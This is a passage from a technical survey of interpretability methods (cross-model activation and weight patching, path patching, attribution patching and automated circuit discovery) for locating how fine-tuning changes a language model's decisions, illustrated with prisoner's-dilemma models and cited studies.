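which means the donor's first $\ell$ layers followed by the rest of the recipient's. Sharma and Trivedi (2026), in *Representational Inertia*, describe the patched model in this way, and other researchers call the technique model stitching. Before the first layer, the hybrid is the recipient apart from its embedding. After the last, it is the donor apart from the final rescaling and the unembedding matrix. A sweep through the layers will therefore run from roughly the recipient's answer to roughly the donor's for any pair of models, whatever training has changed.

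If training changed only layer 5, for example, T would be 0 at every layer before it and 1 at every layer after it. A patch at layer 20 would close the whole gap even though layer 20 is identical in the two models.

The layer at which T rises is more informative than how high T rises, but it depends on the direction of the patch. Suppose a trained model cooperates because of changes in layers 5 and 20, and neither change has any effect alone. When the trained model is the donor, the hybrid starts to cooperate only at layer 20, once it contains both changes. When the untrained model is the donor, the hybrid stops cooperating at layer 5, as soon as it loses one of them. Sharma and Trivedi found this pattern in some behaviours, which took many more fine-tuned layers to install than to remove. They point out that a reversal at some layer could mean either that the change lies at or below that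 layer or that the later layers cannot overcome the representation they receive.

Hybrids can also behave unlike either model. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) combined layers from base models and their fine-tuned versions and asked the hybrids whether German texts came from a human or an AI. Performance was measured as sensitivity, which is 0 at chance and negative when a model ranks the texts the wrong way round. The base version of Apertus, an 8-billion-parameter model, scored 0.43 on textbook summaries, and the fine-tuned version scored −0.04.

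A hybrid with the first 8 of the fine-tuned model's 32 layers scored −0.50, a transfer of about 200 per cent. With only the first fine-tuned layer, it scored 0.73, a transfer of about −64 per cent. The Apertus hybrids also did a control task that fine-tuning had barely affected, judging whether factual statements were true. Their scores stayed within 0.02 of the range between the two models, so stitching doesn't always distort a model's judgments. But the models were far above chance on the control task, so small disturbances may have mattered less. Laubrock concludes that the early layers can carry the difference into another model, which doesn't prove that they compute it.

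Copying the stream at only some positions gives more information, because the recipient keeps its own activations at the others. At layer 16, Laubrock copied activations from the fine-tuned Apertus model into the base model. The base model still scored 0.43 when Laubrock copied the activations at the positions of the text. Copying those at the positions after the text, where the prompt asks the question, lowered the score to −0.42. In the prisoner's dilemma, a researcher could compare the positions that state the opponent's last move with those that ask for a choice.

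A result of zero at one layer is still ambiguous, because later positions may already contain information from the recipient's version of the text. Laubrock transferred 22 to 46 per cent of the difference by copying activations at the text positions between layers 2 and 12.

### The entity-tracking study

Prakash and colleagues patched attention heads instead of the whole residual stream. They wanted to know why training a model on arithmetic also makes it better at entity tracking. In their version of this task, a model reads which object is in each of seven boxes and then completes a sentence such as "Box F contains the". They used 500 problems to compare Llama-7B with three models fine-tuned from it. Guessing would give an accuracy of 0.14.

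| Model | Fine-tuned on | Accuracy | Accuracy with only the 72 heads found in Llama-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | (not fine-tuned) | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Vicuna-7B | Conversations | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| Goat-7B | Arithmetic, with LoRA | 0.82 | 0.73 |
| FLoat-7B | Arithmetic, without LoRA | 0.82 | 0.72 |

The researchers first used path patching, which tests the connections between components, to find 72 heads that together perform the task in Llama-7B. They then mean-ablated all the remaining heads, leaving the MLP blocks intact. The 72 heads preserved 88 to 97 per cent of the full accuracy in the fine-tuned models, while random sets of heads preserved almost none. When the researchers searched for circuits directly in Goat-7B and FLoat-7B, they found larger ones of about 175 heads that roughly contained the original circuit.

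"Position Transmitter" heads pass on where in the text the correct object appears. "Value Fetcher" heads use this information to find the object and bring it to the position where the model answers. Patching within each model showed that the groups of heads kept the same roles after fine-tuning.

To explain the gain in accuracy, Prakash and colleagues copied the outputs of each group of heads from Goat-7B and FLoat-7B into Llama-7B. Copying only the Value Fetcher heads' outputs raised Llama-7B's accuracy to that of the fine-tuned models. Copying the Position Transmitter heads' outputs also raised it substantially, but not to that level. They concluded that fine-tuning had strengthened an existing mechanism instead of building a new one.

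The evidence that the models share a mechanism is strong for this task, but it is less clear which step improved. The Value Fetcher heads bring the answer to the last position, so copying their output gives Llama-7B the donor's answer almost directly. This would work even if fine-tuning had left those heads unchanged and they had only received better information about the object's position. Prakash and colleagues suspect that both the shared heads and the additional ones contributed. They copied activations only from the fine-tuned models into Llama-7B, so the patches don't show whether the fine-tuned models depend on any one group of heads.

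### Inherited differences and a component's own changes

The same ambiguity affects any component with a high transfer fraction. Its output may differ between the models because training changed the component or because training changed something earlier. Write $A(x_A)$ for the component's output in model A, where it reads A's stream, and $B(x_B)$ for its output in model B. The difference between them splits exactly into two parts:

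$$A(x_A) - B(x_B) = [A(x_A) - A(x_B)] + [A(x_B) - B(x_B)]$$

The first bracket applies the same weights to two different inputs, so it measures the difference the component inherits from earlier layers. The second applies different weights to the same input, so it measures the change in the component itself. If training did not change a component's weights, the second bracket is zero, no matter how large the component's transfer fraction is.

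For example, suppose we measure one head by its direct contribution to the decision score. The table gives that contribution for each combination of weights and input.

| | Reads A's stream | Reads B's stream |
|---|---|---|
| **A's weights** | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| **B's weights** | 0.4 | 0.2 |

The total difference is 1.5 − 0.2 = 1.3. By the formula, the head inherits 1.0 of this and its own change adds 0.3. We could also measure the head's own change on A's stream, where it is 1.5 − 0.4 = 1.1, which leaves only 0.2 inherited. Both calculations are correct, but their results differ by 0.8 because the new weights have a much larger effect on the new input. Anyone reporting this split therefore has to state which input they used.

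Zhou measured this kind of dependence for large blocks of layers. The study combined the early layers of a base model or its fine-tuned descendant with the late layers of either model, then scored the next token at the first point where the two models disagreed. The table shows how many logits the fine-tuned late layers added to the fine-tuned model's preferred token relative to the base model's.

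| Fine-tuned models | After the base model's early layers | After their own early layers |
|---|---|---|
| OpenMath2, on mathematics prompts | 3.43 | 3.28 |
| Average of five instruction-tuned models | 0.76 | 2.44 |

The late layers of OpenMath2 work almost equally well on either input, whereas in the instruction-tuned models most of the effect depends on what the earlier layers have learned. A study that patched only the late layers of each fine-tuned model would find a large effect in both cases and miss this difference.

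These models differ in many ways besides this one, so Zhou also ran a controlled experiment. Zhou fine-tuned two copies of the same model to give identical responses, such as an answer in JSON or spelled backwards. One copy learned to respond to ordinary instructions and the other to meaningless codes. Both followed their instructions at least 99.8 per cent of the time. But the late layers of the copy trained on codes depended more on its own early layers, by 5.6 logits in Qwen3-4B and 4.2 in Llama-3.1-8B. The difference had the same sign in all six pairs of training runs, though its size varied widely. Two models can therefore produce the same outputs while dividing the computation differently between their layers, as the deontological and utilitarian models might when both cooperate.

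In *TuCo*, Nuti, Franzmeyer and Henriques (2025) calculate how fine-tuning changed each layer's output by running the pretrained and fine-tuned versions of the layer on the fine-tuned model's stream and subtracting one output from the other. Scaling these changes up or down alters the model's stated views. In Llama 2 13B, making them 25 per cent larger increased the model's agreement with Christian beliefs by 24 per cent. The TuCo measure compares the total size of the changes with that of the pretrained outputs. It measures how much fine-tuning affected a response, but not whether fine-tuning pushed the response towards cooperating or defecting.

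### Swapping weights instead of activations

Weight patching isolates the change in a component itself. The researcher copies the donor's weights for one component, rather than its activations, into the recipient and runs the recipient on the same prompt. The earlier layers are still the recipient's, so the component receives $x_B$ and outputs $A(x_B)$. The only direct change from the unpatched recipient is $A(x_B) - B(x_B)$, the second bracket of the formula.

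To continue the earlier example, suppose copying a head's activation raises the recipient's score from −1.0 to +0.6, while copying only its weights raises it to −0.6. The transfer fractions are 0.40 and 0.10. The change in the head itself accounts for 0.10 of the gap, and the other 0.30 depends on what the head receives from earlier layers in the donor. The researcher should then look in those layers for the source of the difference. This calculation works for one component at a time, because if the researcher swaps several at once, the later ones no longer receive the recipient's original residual stream.

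Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Patching*, compared the two methods on pairs of base and instruction-tuned Llama models with 3 to 13 billion parameters. They tested six simple instructions, such as writing a response in capital letters or without commas, and patched attention heads and individual neurons within MLP blocks. They scored each patch by how far it moved the base model's internal state towards a direction associated with following the instruction, as a share of the gap between the two models.

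On the capital-letters task, activation patching mostly selected heads in the middle layers, and weight patching mostly selected neurons in the early layers. The two lists overlapped little. Removing a few of the heads selected by activation patching sharply reduced performance, but restoring them in the base model recovered little of it. Restoring the early neurons selected by weight patching recovered much more. Sun and colleagues conclude that the early neurons carry the trained change and that the heads collect it and pass it on.

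To test this account, the researchers traced which early neurons supply the 20 most important heads. Weight patching had also selected, on average, 54 to 57 per cent of these neurons for the best-matching head in each task, but only 34 to 37 per cent across all 20 heads. This overlap supports a link between the two sets of neurons but does not rule out other sources. The detailed evidence also comes mainly from one task, and the researchers chose the six tasks because they could find a usable internal direction for each.

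Weight patching has practical limits too. In many models, several heads share the matrices that produce their keys and values, so the heads' weights are not fully separate. Sun and colleagues swapped only each head's query and output matrices, which leaves out any effect of training on the shared ones. They also found that no single early neuron accounted for the behaviour, but removing a fairly small set of them could make it collapse. Swapping components one at a time could miss such a group.

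Testing every neuron in the 3-billion-parameter model took about 25 hours per analysis. An approximation that multiplies each change in a weight by the score's sensitivity to that weight took 6 seconds. It found 80 per cent of the top 1,000 neurons in that model but only 49 per cent in the largest one, so researchers need to confirm its best candidates with exact swaps. Gemma2-2b-it has 234 components, few enough that researchers should be able to use exact swaps from the start.

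### When two models share coordinates

Copying activations between models works only if the recipient can use the donor's vectors. Weight patching has the same requirement, because the donor's weights have to read from and write to the recipient's residual stream. Prakash and colleagues noted that fine-tuning could have made the model encode the same information in an entirely different way. The patches raised Llama-7B's accuracy, which is evidence that this didn't happen, because incompatible vectors would be unlikely to improve a model's answers.

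Similarity scores are limited evidence that activations can be copied between models. Laubrock compared activations using centred kernel alignment, which equals 1 when two models arrange the same inputs in the same way. In OLMo 2, OLMo 3 and Apertus, the base and fine-tuned versions scored between 0.97 and 0.999 at the positions of the text. But the measure ignores rotations, so two models with completely different coordinates could also score 1. The score also tends to be too high when there are few inputs and many dimensions, as in this study.

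A more direct test is to train a linear classifier on one model's activations and apply it to the other's, which should fail if the coordinates differ. Laubrock's classifiers lost little accuracy at the text positions when moved between models, but they lost much more in the upper layers at the last position, where the model forms its answer. Training may have changed what the model represents there without rotating its coordinates, but either way, patches near the answer need the most care.

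To test for rotation, Zhou used half the prompts to find the rotation that best aligned each pair of models, then applied it to patches on the other half. The average interaction between early and late layers was 1.61 logits without the correction and 1.62 with it, so a single overall rotation can't explain those results.

A cruder test is whether the hybrid still writes sensible text. Sharma and Trivedi stitched together six pairs of base and fine-tuned models. Five of the hybrids gave unusable responses at most 10 per cent of the time. The sixth, made from Llama 2 7B models, did so 52 per cent of the time, mostly when the stitch was more than about 30 per cent of the way through the layers. Models with a shared ancestor are therefore not always compatible. Fluent text also doesn't prove that a patch carried the intended information, since a model might ignore a vector it can't use and still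 write fluently.

It is also possible to subtract the disruption that comes from crossing models. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) does this for arithmetic, where a digit carried over from the previous column changes the answer. The researchers copy activations from another version of the model twice, once from a problem with the opposite carry and once from the same problem that the recipient is solving. The effect of the carry is the difference between the two results:

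$$\Delta = m(h_{\text{opposite}}) - m(h_{\text{same}})$$

Here $m$ is the recipient's preference for the changed digit after receiving the activations $h$. The same control would work for the prisoner's dilemma. The recipient would run on a prompt in which its opponent defected, first with the donor's activations from a prompt in which the opponent cooperated, then with the donor's activations from the defection prompt. The difference between the two results would show whether the recipient can use the donor's representation of the opponent's move. This control can't replace the transfer fraction, because it removes the difference between models that cross-model patching is meant to measure.

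The two Gemma models should be easier to compare than most of the pairs in these studies. Each differs from the same instruction-tuned model only by a small adapter, while the studies mostly compared base models with versions that had gone through large-scale training. Even so, running the classifier and rotation tests on them would take little extra work.

Models with different ancestors need another approach, such as training a connector, a function that translates one model's activations into the other's coordinates. Sharma and Trivedi cite earlier work that used a learned network to move steering vectors between unrelated models. Steering vectors push a model towards a behaviour. A flexible connector trained on moral scenarios might learn to produce the donor's answer itself. A simple linear connector, trained on unrelated text and tested on new prompts, reduces that risk.

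Anthropic's *A "diff" tool for AI* (2026) compares two models with different architectures without copying activations between them. The researchers trained one dictionary of internal features on both models. It has a shared section and a separate section for each model, because earlier versions without these sections tended to force matches between features that were unique to one model. The researchers then strengthened or suppressed individual features to see whether they affected behaviour.

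In a comparison of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Qwen3-8B, strengthening a feature found only in Llama made Llama assert American superiority, but suppressing the feature had no noticeable effect. So the feature can produce this behaviour, but Llama doesn't seem to need it for its usual answers. Anthropic describes this comparison method as a way to screen for possible differences, since one comparison can produce thousands of features and only a few may matter.

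Another option is to patch between two prompts within each model, for example one where the opponent cooperated and one where it defected, and then compare the results between models. No vector moves between the models, so their coordinates don't need to match. But if the models don't share an ancestor, head 3 in layer 10 of one has no natural counterpart in the other, and the researcher has to match components by what they do and how they connect.

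## Measuring the connections between components

A list of components with high transfer fractions doesn't show how a signal travels between them. Suppose that in one model, a head retrieves the opponent's last move and passes it to a second head. The second head passes it to an MLP block, which adds 2 to the score for cooperating. In another model, the two heads send separate signals to the MLP block, which adds 2 only when it receives both. Removing any one of the three components lowers the score by 2 in either model, so the two lists are identical, even though only the first model connects the heads.

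### Patching one edge

Path patching measures the connections between components. Wang, Variengien and colleagues introduced it in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) and used it to explain how GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The method needs a sender component, a receiver component and two prompts, such as one in which the opponent cooperated and one in which it defected.

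1. Run the model on both prompts and store every component's output.
2. Run it on the original prompt again with the sender's output from the other prompt, holding all other components at their original outputs.
3. Record the input that the receiver now gets.
4. Run the original prompt once more, changing only the receiver's input to the recorded one. Later components respond as usual.
5. Measure the change in the decision score.

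Because the residual stream is a sum, steps 2 and 3 reduce to simple arithmetic:

$$x'_{\text{receiver}} = x_{\text{receiver}} + (s_{\text{new}} - s_{\text{original}})$$

Here $x$ is the stream the receiver reads and $s$ is the sender's output. Wang and colleagues froze only the attention heads and let the MLP blocks recompute, so their "direct" path between two heads may run through MLP blocks. A researcher who counts MLP blocks as components has to freeze them too.

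Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues extended the method to any set of paths in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023). They rewrite the model so that each path has its own copy of the input. For a model with two layers, $f_0$ and $f_1$, this gives

$$G(x_0, x_1, x_2, x_3) = f_1(f_0(x_3) + x_2) + f_0(x_1) + x_0$$

If all four copies hold the same prompt, the model produces its ordinary output. Changing only $x_3$ tests the path that runs through both layers.

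### Direct, indirect and total effects

A small invented model shows how much the result depends on the receiver. Head A outputs $a = 1$ if the opponent cooperated and 0 if it defected. Head B copies that signal, so $b = a$. MLP block C outputs 1 only if it receives both signals, so $c = \max(0, a + b - 1)$. The decision score is $0.5a + b + c$, which is 2.5 when the opponent cooperated. The table shows the effect of changing A's output to 0 in some or all of the places that read it.

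| What receives A's new output | Score | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Everything (total effect) | 0 | −2.5 |
| Only the final sum (direct effect) | 2.0 | −0.5 |
| Only head B | 0.5 | −2.0 |
| Only MLP block C | 1.5 | −1.0 |

The indirect effect is the total minus the direct effect, or −2.0. The three separate edge effects add up to −3.5, which is larger in magnitude than the total. C switches off when it loses either signal, so the sum counts its contribution twice. The edge from A to B also covers two routes, since B affects the score both directly and through C.

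The terms vary between papers. *A Circuit for Plural Reference* (Dang, Nouwen and Poesio, 2026) says that ordinary activation patching measures a component's indirect effect, but all later components respond to the patch, so the result also includes the direct effect.

Direct and total effects can differ greatly. Wang and colleagues found three heads with large direct effects on GPT-2's preference for the correct name. When they ablated all three, the preference fell by only 5 per cent because other heads compensated. A path patch from one of these heads to the final sum doesn't detect that compensation, because it holds the other heads fixed. Researchers therefore need to report both effects.

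### Queries, keys and values

An attention head reads the residual stream in three ways, and each can be a separate receiver. It computes a query $q$ at the position where it writes, and a key $k$ and a value $v$ at every position it can read. Its output at position $j$ is

$$o_j = W_O \sum_{i \le j} \alpha_{ji} v_i \qquad \alpha_{ji} = \text{softmax}_i\!\left(\frac{q_j \cdot k_i}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

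where $\alpha_{ji}$ is the attention weight on position $i$, $d$ is the length of the query and $W_O$ is the head's output matrix. Queries and keys determine where the head attends, and values determine what it copies from there.

| Edge into the head's | What the edge could carry in the prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|
| Query | A signal at the last position that directs attention to the opponent's move |
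| Key | A label marking one "action2" as the opponent's move, not the model's own |
| Value | The information that "action2" means defecting |

Two models might both attend to the opponent's last move but copy different information from it. Their query and key edges would then match, and only the value edges would differ.

In entity tracking, for example, Prakash and colleagues found that the Position Transmitter heads feed the queries of the Value Fetcher heads, so they affect where those heads attend. The Position Transmitter heads get their information through their values, from an earlier group that detects the position of the correct object.

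GPT-2 also passes on locations. A group of heads changes the queries of the heads that copy names, which steers them away from the repeated name. Wang and colleagues separated what this group transmits about the repeated name's position from what it transmits about the name itself, and found that the difference between the two names' logits was roughly

$$2.31\,p + 0.99\,t$$

Here $p$ is 1 if the position signal is correct and −1 if it is reversed, and $t$ is 1 if the name signal is correct, 0 if it is random and −1 if it is reversed. The position signal mattered more than the name signal.

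Changing "cooperated" to "defected" in a moral scenario doesn't change where the opponent's move appears, so a head that transmits only the move's location would write the same vector in both runs. Path patching with this pair of prompts would give that head an effect of zero. To find it, the researcher also needs pairs of prompts that list the two players' moves in different orders.

Testing the query, key and value inputs separately can also show which part of an explanation is wrong. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues studied induction heads, which continue a repeated sequence, in a model with two layers of attention and no MLP blocks. They kept only the paths that the standard account treats as important. The paths into the values explained 64 per cent of the heads' effect on the model's loss, those into the queries 49 per cent and those into the keys 53 per cent. With all three restrictions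 applied together, the remaining paths explained only 28 per cent. Adding more paths, including some for a second behaviour found in one of the heads, raised this to 73.5 per cent.

In Gemma 2, heads share keys and values, so changing a shared key affects several heads. The TransformerLens software library makes a separate copy of the keys and values for each head, and *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) describes this as a way to patch heads independently.

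### Edges between two models

To compare two models, the researcher gives both the same prompt and takes the sender's output from the donor. The receiver and everything after it keep the recipient's weights:

$$x'_{\text{receiver}} = x_{\text{receiver}} + (s_{\text{donor}} - s_{\text{recipient}})$$

This method combines path patching with the cross-model patching that Prakash and colleagues used on whole groups of heads. It isolates the effect that one difference in the sender's output has through the recipient model's receiver, but does not measure any change that training made to the receiver itself.

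For example, suppose an edge's contribution to the score is the strength of the sender's signal, $s$, multiplied by how strongly the receiver reads it, $r$. The donor has $s = 2$ and $r = 1.5$, which gives 3.0. The recipient has $s = 1$ and $r = 0.5$, which gives 0.5. The difference between the edges splits into two parts, like the difference between two versions of a component:

$$r_D s_D - r_R s_R = r_R(s_D - s_R) + (r_D - r_R)s_D$$

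The patch measures only the first part, 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. The second part, 1.0 × 2 = 2.0, comes from the receiver's different weights. If the two senders wrote identical vectors, the patch would have no effect, even though the edge would still work differently in the two models.

Laubrock gives a reason to expect such cases. Linear classifiers could tell true negated statements from false ones at or near the maximum accuracy in every model tested, including base models that answered poorly. Later training improved the answers, mainly by changing how the models used information they already represented. A patch that always keeps the recipient's receiver could miss much of such a change.

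Researchers can recover part of what is missing by copying the receiver's query, key or value vectors after the donor has computed them, so that the patch includes the effect of the donor's matrix for that input. Loos and Eberle copied keys and values this way but kept the recipient's queries. They also found that much of the effect came from a few positions, including the last token of the prompt and the markers that separate the user's turn from the model's. A search for edges should include these tokens as possible senders and receivers, even though they have no moral content.

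### The cost of testing every edge

*Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) reports 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small. The same counting method, with separate query, key and value inputs for each head, gives 74,218 for Gemma2-2b-it. Testing every Gemma edge in both directions on 64 versions of the game prompt would take about 9.5 million runs, compared with about 30,000 for patching whole components.

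Attribution patching replaces most of these runs with an estimate. The gradient of the decision score shows how quickly the score changes as the receiver's input changes. Multiplying it by the change in the sender's output estimates the effect of the patch:

$$\hat{\Delta} = (s_{\text{new}} - s_{\text{original}}) \cdot \nabla_{x_{\text{receiver}}} d$$

If the output changes by (0.4, −0.2) and the gradient is (3, 1), the estimate is 1.2 − 0.2 = 1.0. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) estimates every edge this way with two ordinary runs and one backward pass, which computes the gradients. With two models, the researcher runs each once on the same prompt and computes the gradients in the recipient. Reversing the direction of patching takes one more backward pass, in the other model.

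Syed and colleagues found that attribution patching recovered known circuits better on average than an earlier method that patched edges one by one. But on a task with a small model, its estimates accounted for only 27 per cent of the variation in the true effects and were about twice as large as those effects. Attribution patching is therefore better for choosing which edges to test than for measuring their effects.

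### Where the gradient misleads

The gradient describes only very small changes, so it can miss an edge whose effect has levelled off. Suppose a head's attention weight on the opponent's move is the logistic function $\sigma(x)$, and a patch changes $x$ from 6 to −2. The weight falls from 0.998 to 0.119, a drop of 0.88. But the estimate from the gradient is a drop of only 0.02, because the curve is almost flat at 6.

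In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) correct this by recalculating the attention weights exactly and using the gradient only for later steps. They also found that estimates fail when direct and indirect effects nearly cancel. If the direct effect is 1.00 and the indirect effect is −0.90, the total is 0.10. Overestimating the size of the indirect effect by 10 per cent reduces the estimated total to 0.01, so a researcher might discard the component. To find such cases, Kramár and colleagues repeat the backward pass while blocking one layer at a time, which breaks up the cancellation.

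Hanna and colleagues instead average the gradient over several points between the two prompts:

$$\hat{\Delta}_{\text{IG}} = (s_{\text{new}} - s_{\text{original}}) \cdot \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} g_k$$

Here $g_k$ is the gradient at the receiver when the model runs on the $k$th blend of the two prompts' embeddings. Circuits found using five blends reproduced GPT-2 small's behaviour on six simple tasks at least as well as those from the basic method.

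To compare two models, the researcher has to adapt this version to blend the models' internal activations instead of their input embeddings. Both models receive the same prompt, so if training didn't change the embeddings, every blend of them will be identical and the average gradient will equal one ordinary gradient. Hanna and colleagues describe a similar method that blends activations between prompts. It performs about as well, but the computation it needs grows with the number of layers.

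### Correcting the estimates

*When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) traced most of the method's error to the response of the layers after the patched component, not to the nonlinearity at the component itself. The curvature of the whole network's response was 2 to 66 times as large as the component's local curvature, and the two were almost uncorrelated. Correcting the estimates with local curvature produced errors above 750 per cent, which was worse than making no correction.

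If $\delta$ is the change in an activation and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the score, the true effect is

$$\Delta = \underbrace{\nabla d \cdot \delta}_{\text{attribution patching}} + \underbrace{\tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} H \delta}_{\text{correction}} + \text{remainder}$$

Zhang and Wang calculate the second term without building the full matrix. This calculation takes about three times as much compute per component as one backward pass. They can also divide the patch into smaller steps and correct each one. In the attention example, the true drop is 0.88. One correction raises the estimate from 0.02 to only 0.10, while five corrected steps give 0.92.

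The table shows some of the results for attention heads. The error is the average over the five heads with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One correction | Five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, choosing a name | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 |
| Gemma-2-2B, choosing a name | 16.5 | 9.1 | 6.6 |
| Gemma-2-2B, completing a fact | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 |
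| Llama-3.1-8B, choosing a name | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 |
| Pythia-410M, choosing a name | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 |

The correction works well for most of the name tasks but leaves a large error on facts, and a single step made the Pythia estimates much worse. The paper reports a general reduction of 72 to 90 per cent for one correction on attention heads, but most of its detailed results show smaller improvements.

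Zhang and Wang decide which components need correcting by dividing the size of the correction by the size of the original estimate, and they flag components whose ratio exceeds 0.3. One GPT-2 head ranked 7th by true effect but 27th by attribution patching. Its ratio was 1.32, and the correction moved it to 12th. The threshold also produces many false alarms. In Pythia-410M, it caught 89 per cent of the estimates that were wrong by more than half, but only 36 per cent of the components it flagged had errors that large.

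A few exact patches can also improve the remaining estimates. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, found that many errors on a single prompt have the same sign. Adding the median error from a small sample to the other estimates reduced the average error by up to 26 per cent compared with using the same computing time to check the largest estimates. A component's errors also tend to recur across prompts. For effects averaged over many factual prompts, corrections learned from separate prompts reduced the error by 75 to 79 per cent.

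None of these figures comes from edges between two models. The leading error grows with the square of the change in activation, so estimates may be more accurate for models that differ only by a small adapter. But the Gemma models trained on the prisoner's dilemma differ enough to make opposite choices, so exact tests are still necessary. Testing the 1,000 edges with the largest estimates would take 128,000 runs, with each edge patched in both directions on 64 prompts. Kramár and colleagues also recommend patching random subsets of the remaining components, which gives a statistical limit on the likely size of any missed effect.

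## Listing the pathways that carry the decision

A pathway is a whole chain of edges from the prompt to the answer, and even a small model has far too many chains to test one by one. In Gemma2-2b-it, a signal entering a layer can pass through one of eight heads or skip them by staying in the residual stream, which makes nine options. It can then pass through the MLP block or skip it. That gives 9 × 2 = 18 routes through each layer, and the model has 26 layers:

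$$18^{26} \approx 4 \times 10^{32}$$

Counting each head's query, key and value inputs separately raises the number of routes per layer to 50 and the total to about 10<sup>44</sup>. Including token positions raises the total further, because a head can bring a signal from any earlier token. Researchers therefore discard most edges before they list any pathways.

### Deleting edges that barely matter

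Conmy's team automated this pruning. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, start at the answer and work back towards the input. At each component, their algorithm, ACDC, tries deleting every incoming edge in turn. Deleting an edge means giving its receiver the sender's output from an altered prompt. The deletion becomes permanent if

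$$D(\text{full model} \,\|\, \text{graph without the edge}) - D(\text{full model} \,\|\, \text{current graph}) < \tau$$

Here $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of next-token probabilities is from another, and $\tau$ is a threshold the researcher chooses. A higher threshold leaves a smaller graph. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives the same rule with any task score in place of the divergence, so a researcher could use the decision score.

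ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges in GPT-2 small on prompts such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which the model has to complete with a later year. Earlier researchers had found all 68 by hand. The method was less reliable on other tasks. Its results depended heavily on the choice of altered prompts, and they got worse on the name-completion task when Conmy and colleagues replaced the divergence with a difference between logits.

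In one experiment, the order of testing also changed the result. This can happen when an MLP block needs only one of two identical signals. ACDC discards whichever edge it tests first, because the other still supplies the signal, and then has to keep the second. ACDC could therefore produce different lists for two identically wired models if it tested their edges in different orders.

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) treats such a block as an OR gate. Corrupting edges in an otherwise intact model can miss some of the gate's inputs, so a researcher can instead start from the corrupted run and restore one edge at a time.

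ACDC is also slow, because it needs a separate run for every edge it tests.

### Keeping the highest-scoring edges

Gradient estimates avoid most of that computation. Syed and colleagues sort edges by the absolute size of their estimated effects and keep the top $k$. This method can use the decision score but not the divergence, whose gradient is zero in the unaltered model because the divergence is at its minimum there.

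Sorting edges by absolute size keeps those that oppose the model's answer. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) does this to explain the behaviour completely. To choose $k$, *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) looks for the smallest set of edges that preserves at least 80 per cent of the model's performance, starting with a range from one edge to 5 per cent of all edges. For Gemma2-2b-it, 5 per cent would be about 3,700 edges.

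Because this method scores every edge separately, it can keep an edge into a component while dropping every edge out of it. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports the consequences in models with more than 160 million parameters. The edges ranked highest by averaged gradients recovered only 2 to 15 per cent of the model's accuracy, while ACDC graphs of the same size recovered 79 to 99 per cent.

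Gradient scores look much better on a shared benchmark. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, compared methods by how closely the pruned graph matches the full model's preference between two answers. On their distance measure, where 0 is a perfect match, averaged gradients scored 0.04 on Gemma-2 2B's name completions, against 0.69 for random scores. But the benchmark averages over graphs containing 0.1 to 50 per cent of the edges, and larger graphs dominate the average. A method can therefore score well and still fail on graphs small enough to give a readable list of pathways.

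One team in the shared task improved the selection by resampling the prompts and dropping edges whose scores changed sign. It also reserved a fixed proportion of places for positive edges and treated the final choice as an optimisation problem. This method matched or beat the best baselines on several tasks but did much worse on multiple-choice questions in Llama 3.1 8B, where its distance was 0.45, compared with 0.09 for the simplest gradient score.

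*Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (2024) instead chooses which edges to keep by optimising them all together, so an edge's value can depend on which others remain. In a 13-billion-parameter model, a circuit with 0.04 per cent of the edges matched the full model's performance on one task.

### Tracing back through the largest contributors

Another approach needs no altered prompt. Ferrando and Voita (2024), in *Information Flow Routes*, start from the final residual stream, keep the vectors that contributed most to it, and repeat the process for the source of each one. If a vector $y$ is the sum of contributions $z_1, z_2, \ldots$, they calculate

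$$\text{proximity}_j = \max(\|y\|_1 - \|y - z_j\|_1,\; 0) \qquad \text{importance}_j = \frac{\text{proximity}_j}{\sum_k \text{proximity}_k}$$

where $\|\cdot\|_1$ adds up the absolute values of a vector's entries. For example, suppose (3, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 1) add up to (4, 2). Their proximities are 3, 2 and 1, so their importances are 0.50, 0.33 and 0.17. A threshold of 0.2 would keep the first two.

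Tracing took 5 seconds on a task that took ACDC 8 minutes. It found the name-completion heads that Wang and colleagues identified by patching, along with general-purpose heads that are active on almost any prompt. Ferrando and Voita filtered out most of the general-purpose heads by subtracting the results for a contrasting prompt.

For a moral decision, the method has three weaknesses. A large vector that raises "cooperate" and "defect" equally gets a high importance score, although it doesn't affect the choice. A component that pushes against the final sum gets a score of zero, so the trace leaves out heads that suppress an answer. The method also treats attention weights as fixed, so it can show what a head copies but not why the head attended there. Its advantage for comparing models is that each trace stays inside one model.

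### Searching the pruned graph

Once the graph is small, its pathways are easy to list. In an invented graph, Model 1, head $a$ reads the opponent's move, $m$ is an MLP block and $h$ is a later head. The number on each edge is the fraction of a change in the sender's signal that reaches the receiver.

| Edge | Strength |
|---|---|
| a → m | 0.5 |
| m → h | 0.8 |
| h → answer | 0.9 |
| a → h | 0.2 |
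| a → answer | 0.1 |
| m → answer | 0.1 |

Multiplying along each chain gives the strength of every pathway from $a$ to the answer.

| Pathway | Calculation | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| a → m → h → answer | 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 | 0.36 |
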